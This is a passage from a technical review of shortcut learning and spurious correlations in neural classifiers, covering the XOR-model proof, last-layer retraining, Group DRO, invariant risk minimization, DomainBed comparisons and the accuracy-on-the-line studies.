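To discourage reliance on shortcuts, Puli and colleagues propose losses that favor the same margin on every example. A classifier that relies on the shortcut has larger margins where the shortcut agrees with the label, while one that uses only the core feature has equal margins. In their linear task with fewer parameters than examples, equal margins are possible only with the core feature. Spectral decoupling is one such loss. They prefer to explain its success by equal margins rather than by gradient starvation, because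 it still works on their task, which violates an assumption in the starvation proof. In both explanations, the logistic loss does harm by rewarding ever larger margins on examples the classifier already gets right.

### A proof for a network that learns features

The proofs about starvation, skew and margins apply to linear models or to networks that behave like them. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyzes a two-layer nonlinear network during ordinary training of both layers. Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal, a rule known as exclusive-or (XOR). The third number is the spurious feature, which agrees with the label except in a fraction q of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

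The network has one layer of ReLU units, each of which applies ReLU to a weighted sum of the inputs and multiplies the result by an output weight. Four units are enough for XOR. They apply ReLU to x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁, x₁ + x₂ and −x₁ − x₂, and the label is half the sum of the first two results minus half the sum of the last two. SGD minimizes the logistic loss on a new batch of examples at every step, so the network can't succeed by memorizing.

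Neither x₁ nor x₂ is correlated with the label on its own. The average of y·x₁ is zero, while the average of y·x₃ is 1 − 2q, or 0.8 if a tenth of the examples are exceptions. A unit therefore gets a direct push towards x₃ from the start. Its push towards XOR depends on how far it already leans in the right direction, which is very little at random starting weights. Training then goes through three phases:

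1. In a very short phase, each unit's weight on x₃ takes the same sign as its output weight. Once the signs match, more weight on x₃ lowers the loss.
2. The weight on x₃ grows exponentially. The XOR weights can also grow exponentially, at a similar rate, but the constant push that gets them started is smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of this phase the network's answer is almost always x₃.
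3. In the longest phase, the majority examples have positive margins of about γ and the exceptions have negative margins of about −γ. Growth in the weight on x₃ slows down, and growth in the XOR weights almost stops, because the factor that drives it falls like e^(−γ).

We can derive the balance in the last phase from the gradient weights at the start of this section. The majority pushes the weight on x₃ up with a force of (1 − q)/(1 + e^γ), and the exceptions push it down with a force of q/(1 + e^(−γ)). These forces are equal when γ = ln((1 − q)/q), which is 2.2 for q = 0.1. While γ is below that value, the weight on the spurious feature keeps growing.

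The theorem covers the case where q shrinks faster than 1/log d as the number of inputs d grows. In that case, γ never reaches the balance point during training. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, with suitable settings, accuracy tends to 1 on majority examples and to 0 on exceptions. The number of steps is of the order that would be enough to learn XOR if x₃ carried no information, so the spurious feature, not a lack of training time, prevents the network from learning the core feature. The theorem doesn't cover longer training.

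If q stays constant, γ can overshoot the balance point, and the weight on x₃ then shrinks. In simulations with 100 inputs and ten units, several units learned the XOR signal after about 500 steps when exceptions were common enough. The network retained x₃, with some units specializing in the signal and others in the spurious feature. In similar runs with 50 units, the network eventually classified both groups correctly.

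LaBonte and Muthukumar call this evidence preliminary and support it with an idealized calculation for a single unit. At the balance point, the signal grows at the rate 2q(1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/q). If it starts at 0.01, it overtakes the spurious feature after the following times:

| Share of exceptions | Balance point γ | Training time until the signal overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 13 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 59 |
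| 0.1% | 6.9 | 404 |

On this account, "late" in the fourth premise applies when exceptions are fairly common, and "never" applies in practice when they are so rare that training ends before the network learns the signal from them. If the training set is fixed, the network may also memorize the exceptions before it learns that signal.

### Core features that the last layer underuses

The strongest evidence against the fourth premise comes from looking inside networks that have already failed. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained ResNet-50 by ERM on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird and background. They tested each network on ordinary test images and on images with the bird on plain gray:

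| Background matches bird in training | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, gray background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Trained on gray backgrounds | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without any exceptions recognized birds on gray backgrounds almost as well as one trained on gray backgrounds. It had learned the features needed to recognize the birds, but a misleading background had more influence on its predictions. Consistent with this interpretation, Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's score for an image is close to the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background.

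Deep feature reweighting reduces a trained network's reliance on spurious correlations by retraining only its last layer. That layer takes a weighted sum of the features below it, so retraining it amounts to logistic regression. The retraining uses a small set of held-out images in which each combination of bird and background is equally common. The method's reported results match or beat those of the best earlier methods on standard tests of spurious correlations, with much less computation.

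The Waterbirds network had already trained on ImageNet, so it may have learned features of birds before it was trained on data with the shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained smaller networks from scratch on images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a digit in the top half as the spurious feature and a harder object in the bottom half that always determined the label. When the digit was 100% correlated with the label, the networks got 0% accuracy on the worst group. But when the harder object was another digit or a piece of clothing, a new last layer could still recover it from the network's features with high accuracy. When it was a car or a truck, a new last layer could recover it well only if the correlation was 95% or 99%.

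Shah and colleagues tested only perfect correlations on their digit-and-photograph images and looked only at the network's output, so their networks may have represented more than they used. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis, a perfect correlation is the extreme case because it leaves no exceptions to oppose the shortcut. In their theorem, the signal weights stay close to their tiny starting values, which would leave a new last layer little to work with. When exceptions are common enough, their simulations produce separate units for the signal and the shortcut, and retraining the last layer could give more weight to the signal units. Whether a network suppresses the signal or learns it well enough for retraining to recover it therefore probably depends on how rare the exceptions are and how much harder the signal is to learn than the shortcut. The theorem covers only a two-layer network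 with one kind of signal, so the match with image networks is only suggestive.

Retraining the last layer doesn't always remove the shortcut. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied it to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group, but that the network remains susceptible to spurious correlations. Retraining also requires balanced data, so someone has to know what the shortcut is and label it.

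### Learning rate, regularization and model size

If the order and speed of learning matter, optimizer settings should too. On CelebA, Puli and colleagues found that changing the learning rate and weight decay changed the worst-group accuracy of ordinary ERM by more than 20 percentage points. The best run used a large learning rate and strong weight decay, and was stopped after 13 passes over the data. Its loss was about 0.4 both on the examples that fit the shortcut and on the exceptions. In a run with a lower learning rate, the loss was higher on the exceptions than on the rest. Puli and colleagues suggest that large steps and strong decay make training unstable enough to keep margins from growing, which has a similar effect to their own loss functions. The runs they compare differ in more than one setting, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

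These settings also affect how large the failure looks. For ERM on CelebA, Pezeshki and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 40.4%. Puli and colleagues report 57.5% when they chose the settings by average accuracy over the two classes, and 72.8% when they chose them by worst-group accuracy. Part of a new method's improvement over ERM can therefore come from a poorly tuned baseline. Puli and colleagues' best losses still did better than ERM, at 76.7% and 82.8% under the same two criteria, though each figure averages only two runs.

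Tuning has failed to remove shortcuts on other tasks. Shah and colleagues searched over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay on the data with the 95% linear feature, and the best networks still ignored the perfect features. In the linear task of Puli and colleagues, the model still relied on the shortcut when trained with an L2 penalty. This penalty favors whichever features achieve a margin with the smallest weights, so it can increase reliance on a shortcut that has a large scale.

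The number of parameters doesn't have a simple effect either. A larger model memorizes exceptions more easily, which removes their influence on the shared features. But the logistic regression with 300 parameters and 1,000 examples also learned the shortcut, so having fewer parameters than examples isn't enough to prevent it. Changing the mix of examples has a more direct effect. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that discarding some of the majority examples raises the share of exceptions, which in their analysis slows the early growth of the spurious feature. But this also shrinks the training set, and Puli and colleagues note that models overfit smaller sets more easily.

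## Whether a different training objective does better

ERM minimizes the average loss over all the training data, so it favors any feature that predicts the label on average, including a spurious one. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) attribute failures under distribution shift to this averaging. In their example, 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on green pasture, and 90% do in another. The difference suggests that the link between cows and grass may change again elsewhere, but shuffling the two collections together loses this information. On this view, an objective that accounts for differences between environments or groups should do better than ERM on the same images.

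### Minimizing the largest group loss

Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of the group on which the model does worst. It looks for the model f that minimizes

max over groups g of R_g(f),

where R_g(f) is the average loss on group g, such as waterbirds on land. In the noisy-shape case, ERM chooses the background rule, which has the lower average error (5% against 20%), while Group DRO chooses the shape rule, which has the lower worst-group error (20% against 100%).

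The average loss over any mixture of the groups is at most the largest group loss. If the largest group loss is small, the average loss therefore stays small however the sizes of the groups change, even if the correlation between label and background reverses. This guarantee doesn't apply if the images within a group change, for example because of a new camera.

Sagawa and colleagues, who built Waterbirds, trained Group DRO models with a variant of SGD that keeps a weight for each group. The algorithm raises the weights of groups with a high loss and multiplies each example's loss by its group's weight. Training takes about as long as with ordinary SGD.

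The main difficulty is that large networks can fit every training example. Such a network has almost no loss in any group, so it nearly minimizes both the average and the largest group loss, and Group DRO does not favor a different model. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also tried early stopping and much stronger weight decay (10,000 times the usual setting on Waterbirds). They used Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither, and models can use words such as "never" as a shortcut for predicting "contradicts".

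| Data | Regularization | Worst-group accuracy, ERM | Worst-group accuracy, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | strong weight decay | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | strong weight decay | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
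| MultiNLI | early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Under standard regularization, Group DRO brought no improvement on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI, but it gained 17 points on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues include that gain in their table, though they write that Group DRO brings no improvement in this setting. Strong regularization still made a large difference on all three data sets. Once a network can no longer fit all the training data, fitting some groups better means fitting others worse. With strong weight decay on Waterbirds, ERM got only 35.7% of the worst group's training images right, while Group DRO got 97.5%.

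Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. In the same Group DRO model, accuracy dropped by 15.4 points for the smallest Waterbirds group and 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the size of the group and C is a tuned constant. The added term is ten times larger for a group of 56 images than for a group of 5,600. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

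Much of the gain comes from knowing the groups rather than from the maximum in the formula. In a wider search over settings, Sagawa and colleagues compared Group DRO with ordinary training on batches that sample every group equally often:

| Data | ERM | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

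On the two image tasks, equal sampling achieves more than 85% of Group DRO's improvement in worst-group accuracy. On MultiNLI, equal sampling does slightly worse than ERM, apparently because the network fits the rare group better but the others worse. Both methods require identifying the shortcut in advance and labeling it in every training example. Retraining only the last layer requires similar labels, but for a smaller set of examples.

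### One classifier for every environment

Often an engineer knows which hospital or camera each image came from but not which feature is the shortcut. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is meant for this situation. Arjovsky and colleagues introduce it with a regression problem. A cause X₁ has variance σ², the label Y equals X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and an effect X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1. The value of σ² differs between environments. The best linear prediction of Y has these coefficients:

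| Features used | Coefficients when σ² = 10 | Coefficients when σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

ERM gives most of the weight to X₂, which predicts Y more precisely. If something sets X₂ to a million in a new environment, the prediction is off by about 900,000. The regression on X₁ alone has the same coefficient in both environments and keeps working.

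Group DRO does not solve this problem if the groups are the environments. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard regularity conditions, a model that minimizes the largest environment loss is a stationary point of some weighted average of the environment losses. Here, a model that minimizes any such average gives X₂ a large weight. The groups in Waterbirds contain more information, because they separate the images that follow the shortcut from those that contradict it.

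IRM splits the model into a representation Φ, which transforms the input, and a classifier w, which makes a prediction from the result. It minimizes the total loss over the training environments,

Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), subject to w minimizing Rₑ(v∘Φ) over all classifiers v, in every environment e.

The constraint requires a single classifier to be the best one in every training environment. If Φ keeps the background of an image, the best classifier gives the background more weight in an environment where it matches the label 90% of the time than in one where it matches 80% of the time, so no single classifier is best in both. A single classifier can be best in both environments if Φ keeps only the shape.

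Each constraint contains a minimization of its own, which makes the problem very hard to solve directly. The practical version, IRMv1, works with the whole model f and minimizes

Σₑ [Rₑ(f) + λ·(slopeₑ)²],

where slopeₑ is the derivative of Rₑ(w·f) with respect to a single number w, at w = 1. Multiplying the output by w makes all the predictions more or less confident. A slope other than zero means that such a change would lower the loss in that environment, so the model is not the best possible one there. The setting λ determines how much this counts against the average loss.

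### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, the colored-digit task also used in the work on gradient starvation. The label depends on whether the digit is below 5, and this rule gives the correct label 75% of the time in every environment. The color, red or green, agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and 10% in the test environment.

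*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces the task to two bits, one for the digit and one for the color, so the penalty is easy to calculate. The labels are +1 and −1, and the loss is half the squared error. Suppose one model outputs 0.7 with the sign the color indicates, and another outputs 0.5 with the sign the digit indicates. For a model that outputs ±s and is right a fraction a of the time, the slope of the average loss with respect to a multiplier on the output, evaluated at 1, is s² − s(2a − 1).

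| Model | Slope, color 90% right | Slope, color 80% right | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color, ±0.7 | 0.49 − 0.56 = −0.07 | 0.49 − 0.42 = +0.07 | 0.51 |
| Digit, ±0.5 | 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 | 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 | 0.75 |

The color model is underconfident in one environment and overconfident in the other, and no single value of s corrects both. But its squared slopes add up to only 0.0098, while its loss is 0.24 lower than the digit model's. The IRMv1 objective is lower for the digit model only if λ is above about 24. With a smaller λ, IRMv1 selects the color model, as ERM does.

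With small neural networks on the full images, Arjovsky and colleagues got these results:

| Model | Accuracy, training environments | Accuracy, test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on gray images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible use of the digit alone | 75% | 75% |

IRM removed most of the failure, even though the researchers did not specify that color was the shortcut. Its accuracy still fell by four points in the test environment, and Arjovsky and colleagues confirm that the network was not perfectly invariant. The task is also unusually favorable, because it has only one shortcut with two values, and the researchers built it so that an invariant rule exists.

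### When invariant risk minimization fails

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out when IRM succeeds in a simple model. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, core features whose relation to the label never changes, and d spurious features whose averages for each label depend on the environment, all with Gaussian noise. The learner is given unlimited data and the environment of each example. If the input is a linear function of the features and the learner uses linear models, the optimal solution to IRM's objective is free of the spurious features only when there are more than d training environments.

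An example with two spurious features and two environments shows why. Suppose each feature has noise of variance 1. For label +1, the features average (2, 1) in the first environment and (1, 2) in the second, and for label −1 they average the opposite. Each feature is more informative in one environment than in the other, but their sum averages 3 for label +1 in both. A classifier can therefore give the sum the same weight in both environments, which satisfies the constraint and lowers the loss. In a new environment where the averages for label +1 are (−2, −1), the sum indicates the wrong label. Adding a third training environment with averages (2, 2) would rule out the sum, because it averages 4 there, and no other combination of the two features satisfies the constraint in all three environments.

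Each training environment thus rules out one more direction among the spurious features. Photographs can have many such features, but most collections have only a handful of environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that with d environments or fewer, a model that uses only spurious features can satisfy the constraint. If those features are informative enough, it also has lower training error than the best model that uses only core features.

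For nonlinear models, it is possible to construct a predictor that looks almost perfectly invariant. It uses only the core features on inputs close to those of the training environments and behaves like the ERM solution everywhere else. The ERM-like part affects so few training examples that it barely changes the invariance penalty. With 1,000 spurious features and one suitable definition of "close", it affects at most about three in a hundred trillion training examples. In a sufficiently different environment, nearly every input falls in the ERM-like part, and if the spurious correlations also reverse strongly enough, the error rate can exceed 97%.

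The proof shows that IRM's objective does not exclude such a predictor, but not that SGD would find it, and the network trained on Colored MNIST evidently learned a better one with only two environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM fundamentally does not improve on ERM in this setting, which an existence proof cannot establish. But satisfying the constraint on the training environments gives no guarantee for distant ones, so IRM also depends on the implicit bias of the optimizer.

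Kamath and colleagues found a different problem, even in the two-bit task. IRMv1 checks a single slope per environment, so overconfidence on some images can offset underconfidence on others. In their example, the digit is right 90% of the time, and the color is right 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. The table gives the ideal output, which is the average label in the direction that the digit indicates, and the outputs of two models. The second model is the solution when the constraint covers only a rescaling of the output, as in IRMv1.

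| Digit and color | Ideal, environment 1 | Ideal, environment 2 | Full IRM | Rescaling only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Conflict | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.29 |

The model in the last column is too confident when digit and color agree and too cautious when they conflict. The two errors cancel exactly in both environments, so the slopes are zero, and its training loss is lower than the loss of the model that ignores color. When color is right only 10% of the time, its loss is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for full IRM. All three models still choose the label that the digit indicates and are 90% accurate, so in this example the weaker constraint harms only the model's confidence.

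Like Group DRO, IRMv1 has difficulty with networks that fit every training example. With the logistic loss, an example with margin m contributes −m/(1 + e^m) to the slope, which is only −0.0005 at a margin of 10. A network that has memorized every training label with large margins therefore has a slope near zero in every environment, whatever features it uses.

### DomainBed

Researchers have proposed many other objectives for domain generalization, the task of training on several environments, or domains, and then doing well on one from which no data were available. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) suspected that the published results could not be compared because they came from different networks, data and tuning, so they built a common test suite called DomainBed. The figures here come from the first version of their paper, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, which covered nine algorithms,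 seven data sets and three ways of choosing settings.

The data sets include Colored MNIST, rotated digits, the camera-trap pictures from *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, and PACS (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used each domain in turn as the test domain. For every algorithm and test domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings, and they repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. For every data set except the digits, they started from a pretrained ResNet-50 and used the same augmentation for all the algorithms.

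| How the settings were chosen | ERM | Best rival | Group DRO | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On held-out images from the training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% (CORAL) | 65.5% | 66.0% |
| By leaving out one training domain at a time | 63.8% | 64.7% (MMD) | 61.8% | 62.9% |
| On images from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.4% (MMD) | 68.4% | 69.2% |

CORAL and MMD both push the network to produce features with similar distributions in every domain. No algorithm in DomainBed beat ERM's average by as much as one point. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also compared their ERM networks with the best published results on four data sets, and ERM did better on all four, for example 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS. They credit the larger network, augmentation and careful tuning, which they note might also help rival methods. Group DRO's scores are weak evidence about its success on Waterbirds, because DomainBed treats whole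 domains as the groups.

Under the second and third ways of choosing settings, MMD's lead in the averages comes entirely from Colored MNIST. Without that data set, ERM is ahead by 0.3 points in both cases. In the third row, IRM beats ERM on Colored MNIST, 70.2% to 58.5%, but averages almost two points less on the other six data sets. Colored MNIST is also the only one of the seven in which the relation between image and label changes from domain to domain. In the others, a sketch of a dog is still a dog, so one rule can be right in every domain, and low training error is a reasonable guide to it. DomainBed therefore mostly tests cases in which ERM's objective has no built-in reason to fail.

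### Choosing the settings without test data

In domain generalization, an algorithm's settings, such as the learning rate or IRM's λ, must be chosen without data from the test domain. In Colored MNIST this can undo the effect of the objective. When the reversed environment is the test domain, a rule based on color correctly classifies 85% of held-out images from the training domains, and a rule based on the digit 75%. An engineer who picks the network with the best validation score will therefore pick one that uses color, and will tend to reject any λ large enough to prevent this. With settings chosen by validation score, IRM scored 51.8% on Colored MNIST and ERM 52.0%.

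These scores are averages over three test domains, which is why they are so much higher than the 17.1% that ERM got in the original experiment. In two of the three cases, the reversed environment is part of the training data, so color is almost uncorrelated with the label on average and ERM relies on the digit. Scores of 75%, 75% and 10% would average 53%, close to the measured 52.0%.

Leaving out one training domain at a time for validation doesn't help here either, though it seems closer to the real task. With two training environments, each trial leaves one for training and one for validation. IRM has nothing to compare when it trains on a single environment, and the color rule still does well on the validation environment.

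IRM's 70.2% comes from choosing its settings on the test domain, but an engineer who had labeled test images could train on them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited this method to 20 evaluations on the test domain and don't regard it as a valid benchmark. They argue that choosing settings is a learning problem that needs an assumption about how the test domain relates to the training domains, so an algorithm without a method for choosing its settings is incomplete. By that standard, IRM's success on Colored MNIST shows that a good λ exists, but not how to find it without labeled test images.

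### Stronger baselines and newer comparisons

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023), in *ERM++*, found that ERM itself had room to improve. They kept the average loss and changed the way they trained. They let the validation score determine how long to train, then trained again with the validation images included. They also started from better pretrained weights and averaged the network's parameters over the course of training. On DomainBed's data sets without the digits, average accuracy with a ResNet-50 rose from 64.2% to 68.9%. (The 64.2% is not from DomainBed's first version, whose ERM scores on the same five data sets average 63.8%.)

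The most important change was parameter averaging, without which ERM++ scored 65.9%. Teterwak and colleagues suggest that averaging helps partly by keeping the network near its pretrained starting point, and that this starting point may be more useful for the test domain than anything in the training domains. The best earlier combination of methods, MIRO with SWAD, reached 68.1%. MIRO keeps the network's features similar to the pretrained ones, and SWAD averages parameters. CORAL, which does compare domains, scored 64.5%, only 0.3 points above ERM.

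ERM++ beats all its rivals only when it starts from better pretrained weights. With the usual weights it scored 67.6%, slightly below MIRO with SWAD. Adding MIRO to ERM++ still raised the score by half a point. Even so, the comparison shows that much of an apparent advantage over ERM can come from better training.

In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for networks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks with ERM and eight specialized methods, and chose settings using held-out data from the training domains. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a network trained on the test domain itself.

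| Task and inputs | ERM | Best specialized method | Trained on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen activities, video and audio | 59.8% | 64.9% (MBCD) | 71.1% |
| Actions of people, animals and cartoons, video and audio | 68.9% | 71.0% (MOOSA) | 92.8% |
| Motor faults, vibration and sound | 69.9% | 78.2% (MOOSA) | 99.9% |
| Sentiment, video, audio and text | 65.6% | 66.6% (MOOSA) | 75.2% |

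The gains over ERM on the kitchen activities and the motor faults are larger than Dong and colleagues suggest when they call them marginal. Picking the best of eight methods after seeing the results exaggerates the gains. MBCD, the best method on this kitchen task, came last on the motor faults, below ERM. But MOOSA had a higher average accuracy than ERM in all ten comparisons with several training domains, by 1.0 to 8.3 points. CMRF and JAT also had higher averages than ERM in all ten. ERM is therefore easier to beat here than in DomainBed.

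These gains are only limited evidence that an objective should compare environments. MOOSA adds extra tasks, such as reconstructing one kind of input from another, and CMRF is designed to find flatter minima across the different inputs. Of the three, only JAT explicitly trains the network to hide which domain an example came from. Its margins over ERM were mostly smaller, between 0.5 and 4.1 points.

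### Using unstable features, and removing one shortcut among several

IRM is designed to discard any feature whose relation to the label changes, but such a feature can still be useful if we know how the relation has changed. In the test environment of Colored MNIST, predicting the label from the digit is right 75% of the time, while predicting the opposite of what the color indicated in training is right 90% of the time.

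Unlabeled images are enough to detect the change in this case. If the color is right 90% of the time, digit and color match on 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of images. If the color is right 10% of the time, they match on 30%. A model that adapted to a batch of test images before classifying them could therefore learn to reverse how it uses color. The calculation assumes that the digit is still right 75% of the time, which can't be verified without labels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also see promise in algorithms that adapt at test time.

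Generative classifiers change the objective more radically. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of a label given an image, whereas a generative one learns what the images of each class look like and chooses the class under which a new image is most probable. It has to model the whole image, so it can't ignore the object even when the background is enough to predict the label. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) reports better results than earlier methods on five standard image and text benchmarks for distribution shift.

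Training a generative classifier should help mainly when a network neglects a core feature that would have improved its predictions, as in the perfect-shape case. In the noisy-shape case, a perfect generative classifier would combine the same log-odds as before, 1.39 for shape and 2.94 for background, so it would still follow the background when the two conflict.

Real images can contain several shortcuts. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2022), Li, Evtimov and colleagues studied this case using pictures of cars in which both the background and a nearby object were correlated with the type of car. They found that methods designed to reduce reliance on one shortcut can increase reliance on another.

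Adding a third clue to the noisy-shape case shows how this can happen. Suppose a nearby object indicates the right class 90% of the time, which gives it log-odds of 2.20. Any two of the three clues then outweigh the third, so the best classifier takes a majority vote. If the engineer balances the groups so that the background no longer predicts the label, only shape and object remain, and the classifier follows the object whenever they disagree. It now misclassifies images with the right shape, the right background and a misleading object, which it classified correctly before the balancing. Group DRO has the same weakness if its groups are defined only by background, because its guarantee covers only the defined groups.

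### Hard to beat and robust are different things

DomainBed supports the claim that ERM is hard to beat, at least when hyperparameters are chosen using the training domains and nobody has labeled the shortcut. This doesn't show that ERM is robust, as people sometimes assume, because ERM can match other methods and still fall short of the accuracy possible in a new environment.

In DomainBed's first version, ERM classified 47.2% of the camera-trap pictures from new locations correctly, and the best alternative method classified 49.3% correctly. The difference is small, and both networks were wrong about half the time. The motor-fault results show more clearly how far both ERM and the specialized methods fall short, because almost perfect accuracy is possible on that task. In the hardest of the four operating conditions, ERM scored 42.3% and the best specialized method, MOOSA, scored 51.1%,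 while a network trained on that condition scored 99.8%.

The gap of 57 points rules out the explanation that the new condition is too hard to classify. But it doesn't measure what a better objective could achieve with the original training data, because the network trained on the test domain had information that the others lacked.

ERM's objective is still at fault even though the alternatives also fail, because in Colored MNIST the model with the lowest average training loss relies on color. Waterbirds shows that a different objective can correct a shortcut when labels in the training data identify the examples that contradict it. Without such labels, and with only a few environments, the alternatives have to infer the same information from differences between environments, which many spurious features can mimic.

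## Whether higher test accuracy or broader training data removes the failures

Other objectives rarely beat ERM when nobody has labeled the spurious feature, so engineers mostly keep ERM and try to raise accuracy on the ordinary test set or collect more varied training data. Both usually raise accuracy on shifted data too, but it is harder to tell whether they stop a model from relying on spurious features. Average accuracy can rise while the model gets worse on some images, and a very broad training set may already contain the shifted data.

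### Accuracy on the line

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the original collection steps as closely as they could. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new ImageNet test set, ImageNetV2.

Each extra point of accuracy on the old test images came with more than a point on the new ones, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. This is evidence against one suspected cause of the drop in accuracy on the new images, which was that researchers had spent years choosing models by their scores on the same test set. If part of each improvement had been luck with the old images, the gains should have shrunk on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that the models did not generalize even to these.

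In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern in more than 3,000 models and many other shifts. They plotted each model's accuracy on changed images against its accuracy on ordinary test images. The points often lay close to a straight line after both axes were probit-transformed. The probit of an accuracy is the position on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Without the transform, the points would follow a curve, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

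The R² below is the share of the variation in transformed accuracy on the changed data that the line accounts for:

| Training data | Changed test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A new collection of similar images (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Camera traps, networks pretrained on ImageNet | New locations | 66 | 0.881 |
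| Camera traps, networks trained from scratch | New locations | 63 | 0.536 |

Miller and colleagues list all five among the precise trends, but in the last case the line leaves almost half of the variation unexplained. The other four are much more regular than the theory requires, since bounds like the one by Ben-David and colleagues allow almost any accuracy after a large shift.

To see how to read such a plot, suppose the line for some shift is

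probit(new accuracy) = probit(ordinary accuracy) − 0.5.

| Ordinary accuracy | Its probit | Minus 0.5 | Predicted new accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 0.71 | 0.21 | 58% |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.78 | 78% |
| 98% | 2.05 | 1.55 | 94% |

A network that scores 76% on the ordinary images and 70% on the new ones lies 12 points above the prediction, and this vertical distance is its effective robustness. A network that scores 90% and 78% does better on the new images, but its effective robustness is zero because its ordinary accuracy already predicts the 78%. The line also matches what Recht and colleagues saw, since going from 76% to 77% on the ordinary images raises the predicted accuracy on the new ones by about 1.3 points.

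Changing a network's size, regularization, optimizer, training time or amount of training data (from 1% to 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images) moved it along the line but not off it. More data from the same source therefore improved accuracy on the changed images only by as much as the line predicts from the gain in ordinary accuracy. A network on the line can still make more errors on the new images. In the example, a network that misclassifies 2% of ordinary images misclassifies 6% of the new ones.

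### Equal test scores, different behavior

On the Camelyon17 tissue slides, accuracy at the new hospital is not a linear function of accuracy at the training hospitals. Miller and colleagues found that networks with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. The spread remained when they averaged each model over ten training runs. Strong data augmentation reduced it considerably, but pretraining on ImageNet did not tighten the relation.

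CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise are another exception, and a simple model helps to explain it. Suppose a linear classifier's score for the correct class has mean m and normally distributed noise with standard deviation s. The probit of its accuracy is then m/s. If the shift multiplies all the noise by 1.5, every classifier's probit falls by a third, so they all stay on one line. But suppose the shift triples the noise in only one feature. Of two classifiers with a probit of 1.5 (93% accuracy), the one that uses this feature falls to 0.5 (69%), while one that uses a different feature stays at 93%. In Miller and colleagues' Gaussian theory, how closely the two accuracies correlate likewise depends on how the shift changes the data's covariance.

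D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained the same architecture on the same data several times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. The networks had almost the same test accuracy, but their accuracy varied more on changed data, such as retinal photographs from a type of camera not used in training. An engineer therefore can't use the ordinary test score to choose between these networks.

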